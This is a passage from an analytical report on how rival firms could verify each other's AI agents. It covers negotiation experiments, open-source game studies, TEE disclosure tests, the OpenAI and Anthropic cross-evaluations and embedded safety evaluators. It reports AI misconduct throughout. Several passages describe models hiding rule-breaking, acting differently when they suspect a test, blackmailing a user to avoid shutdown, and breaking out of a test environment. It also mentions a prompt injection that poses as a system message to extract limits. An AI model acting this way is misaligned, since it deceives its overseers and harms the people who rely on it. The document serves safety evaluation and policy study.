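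In the same experiments, how patient an agent was told to be accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how the two sides divided the gains. That instruction may therefore be as sensitive as the price limit. If Birch read that Alder's agent had orders to close quickly, Birch could wait for better terms.

Agents can also lose money to a counterpart that has not inspected them. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes retail negotiations in which buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more than they would have if the two agents had been equally capable. *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, by contrast, found that the company behind a model was a better predictor of who gained than the model's general ability. In another Stanford HAI example, a buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone, but the buyer's agent agreed to pay $900. Neither an agent's owner nor a rival that reads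 its prompt can therefore be sure that the agent will keep to a limit set there.

### Language models that read each other's programs

Experiments on program equilibrium, where programs read each other before acting, are more encouraging. Before language models could write code, reading an opponent's program helped little in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 Prisoner's Dilemma tournament in which every program received its opponent's code. Analysing the code was so unreliable that the highest-scoring programs ignored it.

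In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether language models could predict a program's behavior from its code. They collected 239 programs that people had written for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked each model whether a program would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and descriptive class names, and 84% when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

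In the earlier example, an inspector had to catch at least half of planned defections to make cooperation stable. The 88% score counts correct answers about cooperative programs as well as the rest, so it doesn't by itself show that this threshold was met. The programs' writers also had no reason to disguise them from a language model, whereas Birch would have such a reason if it planned to keep Alder's vans.

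Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents write programs to play against each other. All the agents ran on Kimi K2 and differed only in their instructions. Self-interested agents tried to maximise their score, honest agents tried to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and deceptive agents were allowed to mislead opponents through their code. Each program could read its opponent's code while playing ten rounds. Each agent then saw the other's program and the results, and rewrote its own program. The agents went through ten rounds of programming, and the researchers repeated each pairing ten times.

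The agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same payoffs as the carriers' table (5, 3, 1 and 0), and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player earns one point for taking a coin of its own colour and loses two when the opponent takes one. In both games, every type of agent generally scored best against honest agents. The self-interested and deceptive agents exploited the honest ones only moderately, and the deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. Honest agents often wrote defences against what they had found in the opponent's program.

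To see which type would last, the researchers simulated a population in which higher-scoring types became more common. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of honest agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In the Coin Game, self-interested agents completely replaced the other two types. Full access to the opponent's code therefore did not guarantee that honest behaviour would survive in either game.

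The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first round of programming and much less afterwards. In later rounds the agents could adapt to how the other side had already played, and about 90% of their programs reacted to the opponent's previous one. A record of past conduct may thus replace some inspection between firms that deal often. Inspection would matter more for a first deal, or for one so large that a firm would gain more from a single betrayal than it would lose by ending the relationship.

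Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, used o4-mini to write one player's program in response to the other's, revising it after each trial. The pairs found the best joint outcome in three simple games where both players had to choose matching actions. In a harder game, where they had to meet on a grid to collect food, their scores fluctuated without settling. All four games rewarded the players for succeeding together, so neither could profit by exploiting the other. Reading code might therefore help Alder and Birch agree on which depot to use, but these games do not test whether it would stop either from keeping the vans.

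Lin and colleagues chose short programs because one neural network cannot usefully read another's weights. Rearranging a network's internal units changes its weights file but not its behavior, so two agents that behave alike can have very different weights. A company that wanted its agent to be readable would have to let a short program make the decisions, or publish the agent's rules in words. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* tries the second approach, using a language model to interpret players' strategies written in ordinary prose. Prose is closer than code to a system prompt, but an owner would still have to show that the agent follows the published strategy.

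The games also had lower stakes than corporate competition. Kimi K2 was playing only for points, and it wrote each program in one session. A company with a large contract at risk could have engineers search for weaknesses for months, as the Go researchers in effect did. The moderate exploitation in these games may therefore understate what a determined rival could achieve.

### Whether agents will confide in a sealed environment

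In the NDAI model, a seller's agent reveals the whole invention inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) and nothing outside one. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) tested whether language models behave this way. A model cannot observe what kind of machine it is running on, so it has to rely on its instructions and tools for that information.

Bottazzi and Park had ten language models each act as the seller's agent for ten inventions. The instructions explained the NDAI idea and told the agent to weigh progress towards a deal against the risk of a leak. A buyer's agent then asked for full technical details. The researchers tested four versions of what the seller's agent learned about its surroundings, and ran every combination of model, invention and version five times, for 2,000 runs. Another model scored each reply from 0 (revealed nothing) to 1 (revealed every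 proprietary detail).

| What the seller's agent learned | Average of ten models | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is not in a TEE, and messages may leak | 0.303 | 0.184 | 0.587 | 0.629 |
| It is in a TEE, with no way to check | 0.445 | 0.237 | 0.894 | 0.750 |
| It is in a TEE, and an attestation check passes | 0.468 | 0.640 | 0.926 | 0.219 |
| It is in a TEE, but the attestation check fails | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.437 | 0.009 |

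On average, the models disclosed too much after a warning that messages might leak (about 30% of the details) and too little after proof that the environment was secure (less than half). If Birch sent such an agent to sell its routing method, the agent could leak part of the method in an insecure negotiation and disclose too little to convince Alder in a secure one.

An unsupported statement that the environment was sealed raised average disclosure by 0.142, and a passing check added only 0.023 more. The effect of a passing check varied widely between models. Seven of the ten disclosed more, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 more than doubling its disclosure, while GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5 disclosed less. After a failing check, all ten models disclosed less than they had when told there was no trusted execution environment (TEE).

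Agents gave worrying weight to an unsupported claim, but the claim was in their system prompt, which the owner normally supplies. The experiment does not show that a rival could achieve the same effect by sending the agent a message. The negotiation competition offers closer evidence of this, since Inject+Voss got its opponents to reveal their limits by falsely promising privacy in a message disguised as a system instruction.

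Bottazzi and Park used no real TEE, and their attestation tool returned a prepared answer. This is probably a minor limitation, because a model in a real TEE would also receive the result as text. Their use of disclosure to measure trust creates more uncertainty, because an agent might believe the environment is secure and still withhold details to bargain for a better price. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored zero in at least half of their runs after a passing check, which could reflect suspicion or difficulty continuing the conversation after using the tool. The comparison between passing and failing checks is more reliable because both conditions used identical instructions.

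A company would find it hard to repeat the test under real conditions, because a working NDAI environment hides the seller's replies from everyone outside, including researchers who want to score them. Birch could run the test with an invented secret in an environment that kept a record, but its agent might behave differently with a real secret.

The study grew out of an experiment with Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and then move in secret. Bottazzi and Park compared ordinary negotiations between language models with negotiations in which the players had the confidentiality of an NDAI environment. The players with confidentiality exchanged fewer messages, acted more selfishly, and formed fewer and weaker alliances. Bottazzi and Park had expected them to form more alliances, because a failed negotiation could not expose their plans.

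Bottazzi and Park suspect that the players did not realise they were protected. The protection itself may also have done some of the damage. Players often need several inconclusive conversations before they trust each other enough to make a pact, and an environment that erases every negotiation without a deal would erase those too.

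## When rival developers tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried a mild version of what Alder and Birch are considering. Each ran its own safety tests on models the other was already selling, and both published their results on 27 August. According to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025), they wanted to understand problems that their own tests might have missed. OpenAI (2025) called the collaboration the first major exercise of its kind between AI developers.

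### What each company opened to the other

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic tested the same four OpenAI models. OpenAI ran all its tests through Claude's public API, which lets customers' software send prompts to a model and receive its answers. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models, such as filters, that would have interfered with the tests. The models still tended to refuse dangerous requests, as they had been trained to do.

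Neither company gave the other access to its weights, training data or unreleased models. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August, after the tests but before the reports came out, so Anthropic did not test it.

Each side therefore gave the other little beyond what it already sold to customers. OpenAI saw how Claude behaved with fewer filters, and it published examples of prompts that had got past Claude's training. The tester also revealed its prompts, which had to go through the other company's servers. A developer that kept those prompts could train its next model to pass the same tests.

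### What the tests found

OpenAI's results describe models from mid-2025, which both companies have since replaced.

| What OpenAI tested | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a password secret | The system prompt contains a password, and a simulated user tries to extract it | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored a perfect 1.000 |
| Obeying the system prompt | A simulated user pushes the model to break its instructions over several messages | Both Claude models did slightly better than o3 |
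| Resisting jailbreaks | 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 disguises | Both Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini |
| Answering factual questions from memory | The model may decline if it is unsure | Claude models refused up to 70% of the time; o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more errors |
| Scheming | 13 staged tasks that tempt an agent to cheat or lie, each run 100 times | o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates; Opus 4 with reasoning switched on and o4-mini did worse |

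Claude's refusals kept its number of wrong answers low. But on one set of short factual questions, its ratio of right to wrong answers was about the same as o3's. OpenAI had switched off web search for these tests and noted that the questions were almost trivial for models with search.

The password test resembles a negotiation in which Alder's agent has to protect its reservation price. A perfect score would reassure Alder, but another test gives reason for caution. OpenAI told each model to act as a maths tutor and never give away the answer, then had a simulated student ask for it under various pretexts. The most successful pretext was a calm message claiming to be from a fellow tutor who wanted to evaluate the model's teaching. It worked on six of the seven versions tested. A rival's agent could just as easily claim to be a colleague from Alder's purchasing department.

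OpenAI tested Claude with tools designed for its own models, which could make Claude look either safer or less safe than it was. People trying to break OpenAI's models had written the prompts for the system-prompt test, so those prompts may have missed weaknesses peculiar to Claude. In the jailbreak test, the automatic grader often marked tactful refusals as failures, and did so more often with Claude. After reading many of the transcripts, OpenAI's researchers attributed most of the gap between Claude and their own reasoning models to grading errors, and they published that conclusion even though it favoured a competitor. If Birch were inspecting Alder with a contract at stake, Alder would have less reason to expect such care.

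OpenAI's researchers could also read the reasoning models wrote before answering. When o3 planned to lie, it usually said so plainly. Opus 4's reasoning was harder to interpret because the model often deceived without using words associated with deception there. In one task, Opus 4 got around a limit on computing power and, when questioned, planned an explanation that would avoid "directly admitting" what it had done. An inspector who searched the reasoning for open statements of intent would therefore have caught o3 more often than Opus 4.

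According to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*, Anthropic's half of the exercise covered flattery, whistleblowing, self-preservation and willingness to help people do harm. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* reported no severe misalignment in any model and rated o3 better aligned than Anthropic's Opus 4 on most measures. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than the Claude models to cooperate with harmful requests. This included detailed help with making drugs and biological weapons, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. Claude was more cautious but often flattered users, sometimes to the point of confirming their delusions.

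OpenAI said that Anthropic's results on its reasoning models matched what it had found internally, and that it was already working on most of the weaknesses Anthropic identified. The newest material for OpenAI was a group of unusual scenarios on subjects such as whistleblowing and "Bizarre Behavior". OpenAI did not name any flaw that it had first learned about from Anthropic. A company has little incentive to admit that, but it may also be that two skilled teams testing similar models find similar problems. Confirmation from a competitor is still useful to outsiders, who would otherwise have only the developer's word.

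### How OpenAI lost its access to Claude

In late July 2025, before the results came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude's API. It told *Wired* that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude's coding tools ahead of the launch of GPT-5, violating terms that forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products. OpenAI replied that developers routinely evaluate one another's systems to measure progress and improve safety, and called the decision disappointing because its own API remained open to Anthropic. Anthropic said it would still let OpenAI use Claude for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Techzine reports that both companies said the dispute was unrelated to the joint tests.

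The two companies were arguing partly about where safety testing ends. A developer could ask Claude to write 500 programs and use the same answers to check for hidden sabotage or to measure how far its next product has to improve to win customers. Anthropic's exception for safety work helps only if someone can tell which purpose a request serves, and Anthropic would be making that judgement about its competitor.

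Voluntary access is also a weak safeguard because the owner can withdraw it just when the inspector needs it. Suppose Birch thinks there is a 10% chance that Alder plans to keep the vans, and that Alder would certainly end the inspections if it had such a plan. Suppose an honest carrier has a 20% chance of ending them over an unrelated dispute. If Alder then shuts Birch out in January, the chance that it plans to keep the vans rises only to 36%. If honest carriers ended inspections just 2% of the time, the chance would rise to 85%, and Birch would have good reason to cancel the deal. Even if a contract that limited the grounds for withdrawal could not prevent a withdrawal, it would make one much stronger evidence of a plan to cheat.

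### The agreement that fell through

The two companies later discussed such a contract. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that they had come close to a new testing agreement before that summer's security incidents. These included the July attack in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

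*报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a summary by the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻, gives the main terms of the agreement that OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing. It would have been legally binding, and lawyers for both companies took part in the talks. Each company would have tested the other's models for weaknesses and possible dangers, with API access only to models already on sale. Both promised not to retain the other's data. Such a promise could stop a tester from keeping a rival's answers for distillation, and perhaps stop an owner from keeping the test prompts, but it is difficult to verify because an auditor can confirm that a company deleted one folder without knowing whether another copy exists.

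A deal for OpenAI and Anthropic to test each other's AI reached the contract stage before the companies abandoned it for unknown reasons, according to a podcast summary quoted in Ehsan (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*. Ehsan suggests two obstacles, distillation and legal liability. If Anthropic warned OpenAI in writing about a dangerous flaw and OpenAI released the model anyway, an injured person's lawyers could use the warning in court.

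The liability argument is plausible, because a warning from an expert competitor is harder to dismiss than a complaint from a customer. Refusing to be tested also carries some legal risk, because the same lawyers could ask why the company had turned down a check it once accepted. Ehsan's further claim that cross-testing exposes trade secrets fits this deal less well. Both companies were already selling the models in question, and in 2025 they had opened similar models to each other with some safeguards relaxed. If fear of losing secrets ended the talks, it was probably fear of distillation, which had become a much bigger concern by 2026.

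The companies have kept working together in other ways. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in mid-September that the company had been discussing safety measures with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), which reported his remarks, does not mention a revival of mutual testing.

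### Other exchanges, and a proposal to test before release

According to AI News, Wojciech Zaremba of OpenAI and Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic wanted to extend the 2025 exercise to more subjects and future models, and hoped other developers would do the same. No published exchange of tests involving Google, xAI or a Chinese developer has followed.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share signs of attempted distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports. But the Forum's members do not show one another unreleased models, and xAI does not belong to it, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*.

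A developer can also test competitors' models without their help by using their products like any other customer. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments on models from across the industry, including Claude. In some of the staged scenarios, models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. Researchers who test this way need no agreement, but they have to work with the filters on, and the model's owner can close their account if its terms of service forbid the tests.

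Elon Musk, who runs xAI's parent company SpaceX, has proposed going further. In July 2026 he suggested that competitors have access to each new model for a week or two before its release. The government would step in only if a company ignored a problem that a rival had reported. In September, according to 李's *马斯克提出AI安全新思路*, he added that companies would open their APIs to rivals before launch, each rival would run its own tests, and the companies would publish their testing tools. Musk argued that developers miss their own mistakes, as writers do, and that a model trained to pass familiar tests may learn little else.

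Musk proposes auditing the logs to detect distillation, since a tester that tried to copy the model would leave a record. An audit would expose a crude attempt, but a careful copier could send prompts that looked like safety tests. The owner's logs record what the tester asked, but not what it later did with the answers.

Testing before release would also reveal more confidential information than the 2025 exercise did. Rivals would learn what a new model could do, and roughly when it would go on sale, while they still had time to change their own plans. A competitor has a motive to exaggerate faults as well as find real ones, because a false alarm could delay a rival's launch. Neither company exaggerated the other's faults in 2025, perhaps because the models were already on the market and a harsh report could not have delayed their launch.

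### What tests of a public model leave unknown

Suppose Alder builds its negotiating agent on a model that OpenAI and Anthropic have both tested. Birch would know how that model behaved under the testers' instructions, but not how Alder's prompt, tools and training had changed its behavior. OpenAI's tutor test suggests how much such additions can matter. OpenAI's models accept a developer message, a separate layer of instructions that was not available for Claude, so OpenAI left it out of the main comparison. Including it raised GPT-4.1's score above 0.75 and o3's above 0.98, with no change to either model.

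Alder could make its agent less trustworthy just as easily, by adding a line to the prompt that tells it to find an excuse to cancel in February. That line would not affect any published result for the underlying model. API tests of a product on sale also cannot show what happens inside a developer's own systems. Even if the 2026 deal had been in force, it would not have let Anthropic see the test environment from which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face.

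One of OpenAI's 13 scheming scenarios comes close to testing what Birch wants to know. An agent can get access to a restricted tool only by promising its supervisor not to use it, and then finds that using it would produce a much better result. If a model kept its promise in all 100 runs, Birch could be 95% confident that it would break it less than about 3% of the time in the same situation. That would be more than enough for the van swap if the real decision in February looked the same to the agent as the staged one.

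But the agent may be able to tell a test from the real situation. In what appears to be a run of this scenario, Opus 4 wrote that it might be facing "a test of decision-making under pressure". OpenAI also found cases in which o3 suspected a test. A model that keeps its promises only when it suspects a test would pass and then break them in February. Duclaux and colleagues proved that this kind of substitution would destroy cooperation.

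The owner can tell a test from real use even more easily than the model can. The owner has to know which account belongs to a rival's inspector in order to relax the safeguards for it, and could then send that account's prompts to a better-behaved model. Nothing suggests that OpenAI or Anthropic did this. An inspector could check for it by repeating some of the tests through an ordinary customer account and comparing the answers, but only if the model is on public sale. Alder offers no public accounts for its agent, so Birch would have to accept whatever version Alder chose to connect.

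## What outside evaluators and regulators have been allowed to see

Alder could ask someone who works for neither carrier to examine its agent and tell Birch only whether the agent will honour the February half of the deal. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting neutral evaluators to their offices to reassure governments and the public rather than each other. But the evaluators see records that any competitor would want, so the terms of their access show how much a developer will reveal to an outsider with no rival model to improve.

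Outside evaluators used to test a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, adds that some of the most severe risks appear while a company uses a model internally and depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can examine these procedures as well as the model.

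### The promises of September 2026

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging developers to improve their models more slowly. To let others verify a slowdown, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside the leading companies. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that evaluators at Anthropic would get access comparable to that of its own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not remove a finding simply because it was unfavourable.

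Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge that month, promising evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of evaluation groups, replied on 18 September with an open letter signed by dozens of people, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), the signatories demanded that evaluators get the same access to systems, data, tools and workspaces as a company's internal assessors. They also said evaluators should be able to reach the company's board, publish their results freely and work without fear of retaliation, and that each developer should admit several evaluators with different specialities.

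The coalition's members would gain work and influence if developers accepted these terms. They include METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, and an institute founded by Miles Brundage, whose proposed levels of audit assurance were described earlier. Still, the demand for protection from retaliation addresses a real weakness, because an evaluator that needs the company's permission for its next visit has a reason to soften its current report. Freedom to publish would be harder to obtain, since Amodei had reserved the right to redact in the original offer.

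### How an embedded evaluation works

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: Apollo, METR, the nonprofit research laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of its agreement in detail.

OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. From early December, they have six weeks of access to a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning, selected internal alignment tests, many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its systems are safe. They work on OpenAI's premises and devices but can use some of their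 own tools. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs.

Transluce then writes a report and has editorial control over it. OpenAI receives the report before publication and can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can tell readers if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, but it cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The complete version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can also hear disputes that OpenAI's executives fail to settle.

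Rivals and the public will therefore learn nothing about OpenAI's unreleased models from the published report, although Apollo argued for embedding evaluators on the grounds that some of the worst risks arise in those models.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, with the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes further terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can say if OpenAI declines to confirm something.

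The other two assessors are METR and Goodfire. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It will set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work.

Safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that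 it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

OpenAI has a commercial reason for the approved list, because an engineer can accidentally reveal a training method. But the list also makes it harder for a worried engineer to warn an evaluator in private. Slack poses the same problem on a larger scale, because an engineer's doubts about a safety test may appear just above the schedule for the next model.

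### The fear that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals

In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that people working inside one developer would take its secrets to another. One source said the remedies under discussion included having employees watch evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

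Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators publish until at least 5 October, and that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it already knows choose their own methods and decide what to publish. It reserves the right to review and approve a new firm's reports until that firm is familiar with its models. OpenAI denied seeking approval over entire reports. It said that it normally cuts confidential details and that evaluators can disclose any large cuts. Developers already use a contract, seen by Reuters, that lets evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent.

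The sources were anonymous, but Anthropic's reply confirms part of their account. A right to approve a new firm's report is editorial control, which Amodei had said evaluators should not face. Anthropic can reasonably want to correct a new firm's technical mistakes, but it could do that by sending comments that the firm is free to reject.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could use, but is harder to justify for a finding about how fast a company is developing its models, since there may be nothing to fix.

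METR's work with rival developers shows why they worry about leaks. On its website, METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in pilot risk assessments. It spent much of the autumn inside Anthropic and then agreed to assess OpenAI's largest training run. METR's staff have no model of their own to improve, but they could accidentally pass on an idea by asking an OpenAI engineer why the company does not do something Anthropic does.

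An employee who watches an evaluator can stop them from copying files, but not from remembering what they read. The observer may also make other employees less willing to speak openly. A bar on working at two developers at once would do more to prevent leaks. METR could still send separate teams to Anthropic and OpenAI if the bar applied only to individuals, but would have to choose between the two developers if it applied to whole organisations, and few organisations have the necessary expertise. OpenAI's published protocols also include "cool off periods", a term that usually means a wait between assignments that could conflict.

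Strict separation would also prevent useful comparisons. An evaluator that had examined both Alder's agent and Birch's could say which was more likely to keep its commitments under pressure, without telling either carrier how the other's agent worked. Two evaluators who could not speak to each other might use different tests, so a pass from one might not mean the same thing as a pass from the other.

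Evaluators can also leak information through poor security. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to public AI models in March and run up a large bill. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point METR had mistakenly left exposed. The attempt failed, and METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident. It treated both as near misses and spent more on security. A group that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target, so developers have good reason to keep evaluators on the developers' own premises and devices.

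### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see the private information and publish evidence and conclusions. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

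METR had already been examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research since 12 August. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the project for eleven weeks. It held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models.

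METR published its findings on 5 November. The speeds in this table are multiples of Anthropic's rate of progress between March 2024 and October 2025.

| What METR estimated | Central figure | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at which Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks | About 2 times | 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise METR |
| Growth of scores on Anthropic's index of model abilities | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 times (95% confidence interval) |
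| The same growth, with other developers' models included in the analysis | 1.4 times | Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks |
| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | About 80% | Substantial |

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent progress from speeding up further.

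Readers cannot check much of METR's evidence, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted information. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

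Anthropic's reason is credible. If its records showed that AI agents had made one stage of research five times faster once staff organised them in a certain way, that would help a reader judge whether the acceleration was real and likely to last, but it would also give OpenAI a method to copy. A person with knowledge of earlier dealings told Reuters that what developers regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge risk.

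METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about how to combine it. A reader who sees only the conclusion therefore has to trust METR's judgement on a question that another competent group might have answered differently.

METR's record gives some grounds for that trust. In March, METR (2026) read the unredacted version of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and described the redactions in a published review. In May, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected, among other things, that the company had relied on a staff survey too small and too loosely worded to provide much evidence about risk.

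METR's access also corrected the public record. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic said in the private version that it had plausibly passed that factor, although its central estimate was just below 2 and it thought the estimate more likely too high than too low. Using figures in the private version, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

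Leaving out Anthropic's doubts protected its methods less than the redactions in METR's assessment did. A rival can't copy a technique from a statement that a company may have passed a factor of two, but it could learn that Anthropic was moving faster than the public report suggested, and might speed up its own work in response. METR published that fact in November anyway.

A committee of the British House of Commons has since asked to see the missing evidence. Its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November. Pip White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refusing to provide either the unredacted report or the omitted information. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to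 assess. Byrne (2026) wrote back the same day, under the same title, to request a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a case against publishing the material does not justify withholding it from a committee that would see it in confidence, and that Anthropic's reasoning added to concerns that developers put competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne has the better argument about rivals, since a committee of MPs does not train AI models. Anthropic could still worry about a leak. It chose METR and agreed terms with it in advance, but it could do little to punish an MP who leaked the material in Parliament, because parliamentary privilege protects what members say there. Anthropic could reduce that risk by letting members read one numbered copy in a supervised room, as governments sometimes do with sensitive documents.

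### Apollo's dispute with OpenAI

Less than three weeks after OpenAI announced its pilot, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said this mischaracterised "the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo", and that OpenAI was disappointed by an attempt to influence its decisions while discussions were continuing. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports both statements and quotes OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, who told Axios that the company had "walked the walk" on safety.

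OpenAI's own announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, helps in judging the dispute. It lists four claims for Apollo to assess in two stages:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' controls.
- Strong tests do not provoke them into doing so.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Safeguards could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Apollo had access to one part of one model's training, which let it investigate part of the first claim. It could not establish whether models had misbehaved during internal use, because that requires records of what they did after training. For the first stage alone, OpenAI had promised access to selected public and unreleased models, relevant training data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers. If Meinke's description is accurate, OpenAI offered less than it had announced.

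Chen's statement does not rule out that OpenAI planned to start with narrow access and widen it later. The word "selected" also let the company choose which models Apollo would see. Nightingale, which had criticised the programme from the start, wrote in a memo that the access was less than OpenAI had announced and insufficient for the claims Apollo was supposed to assess. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) also reports the group's view that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

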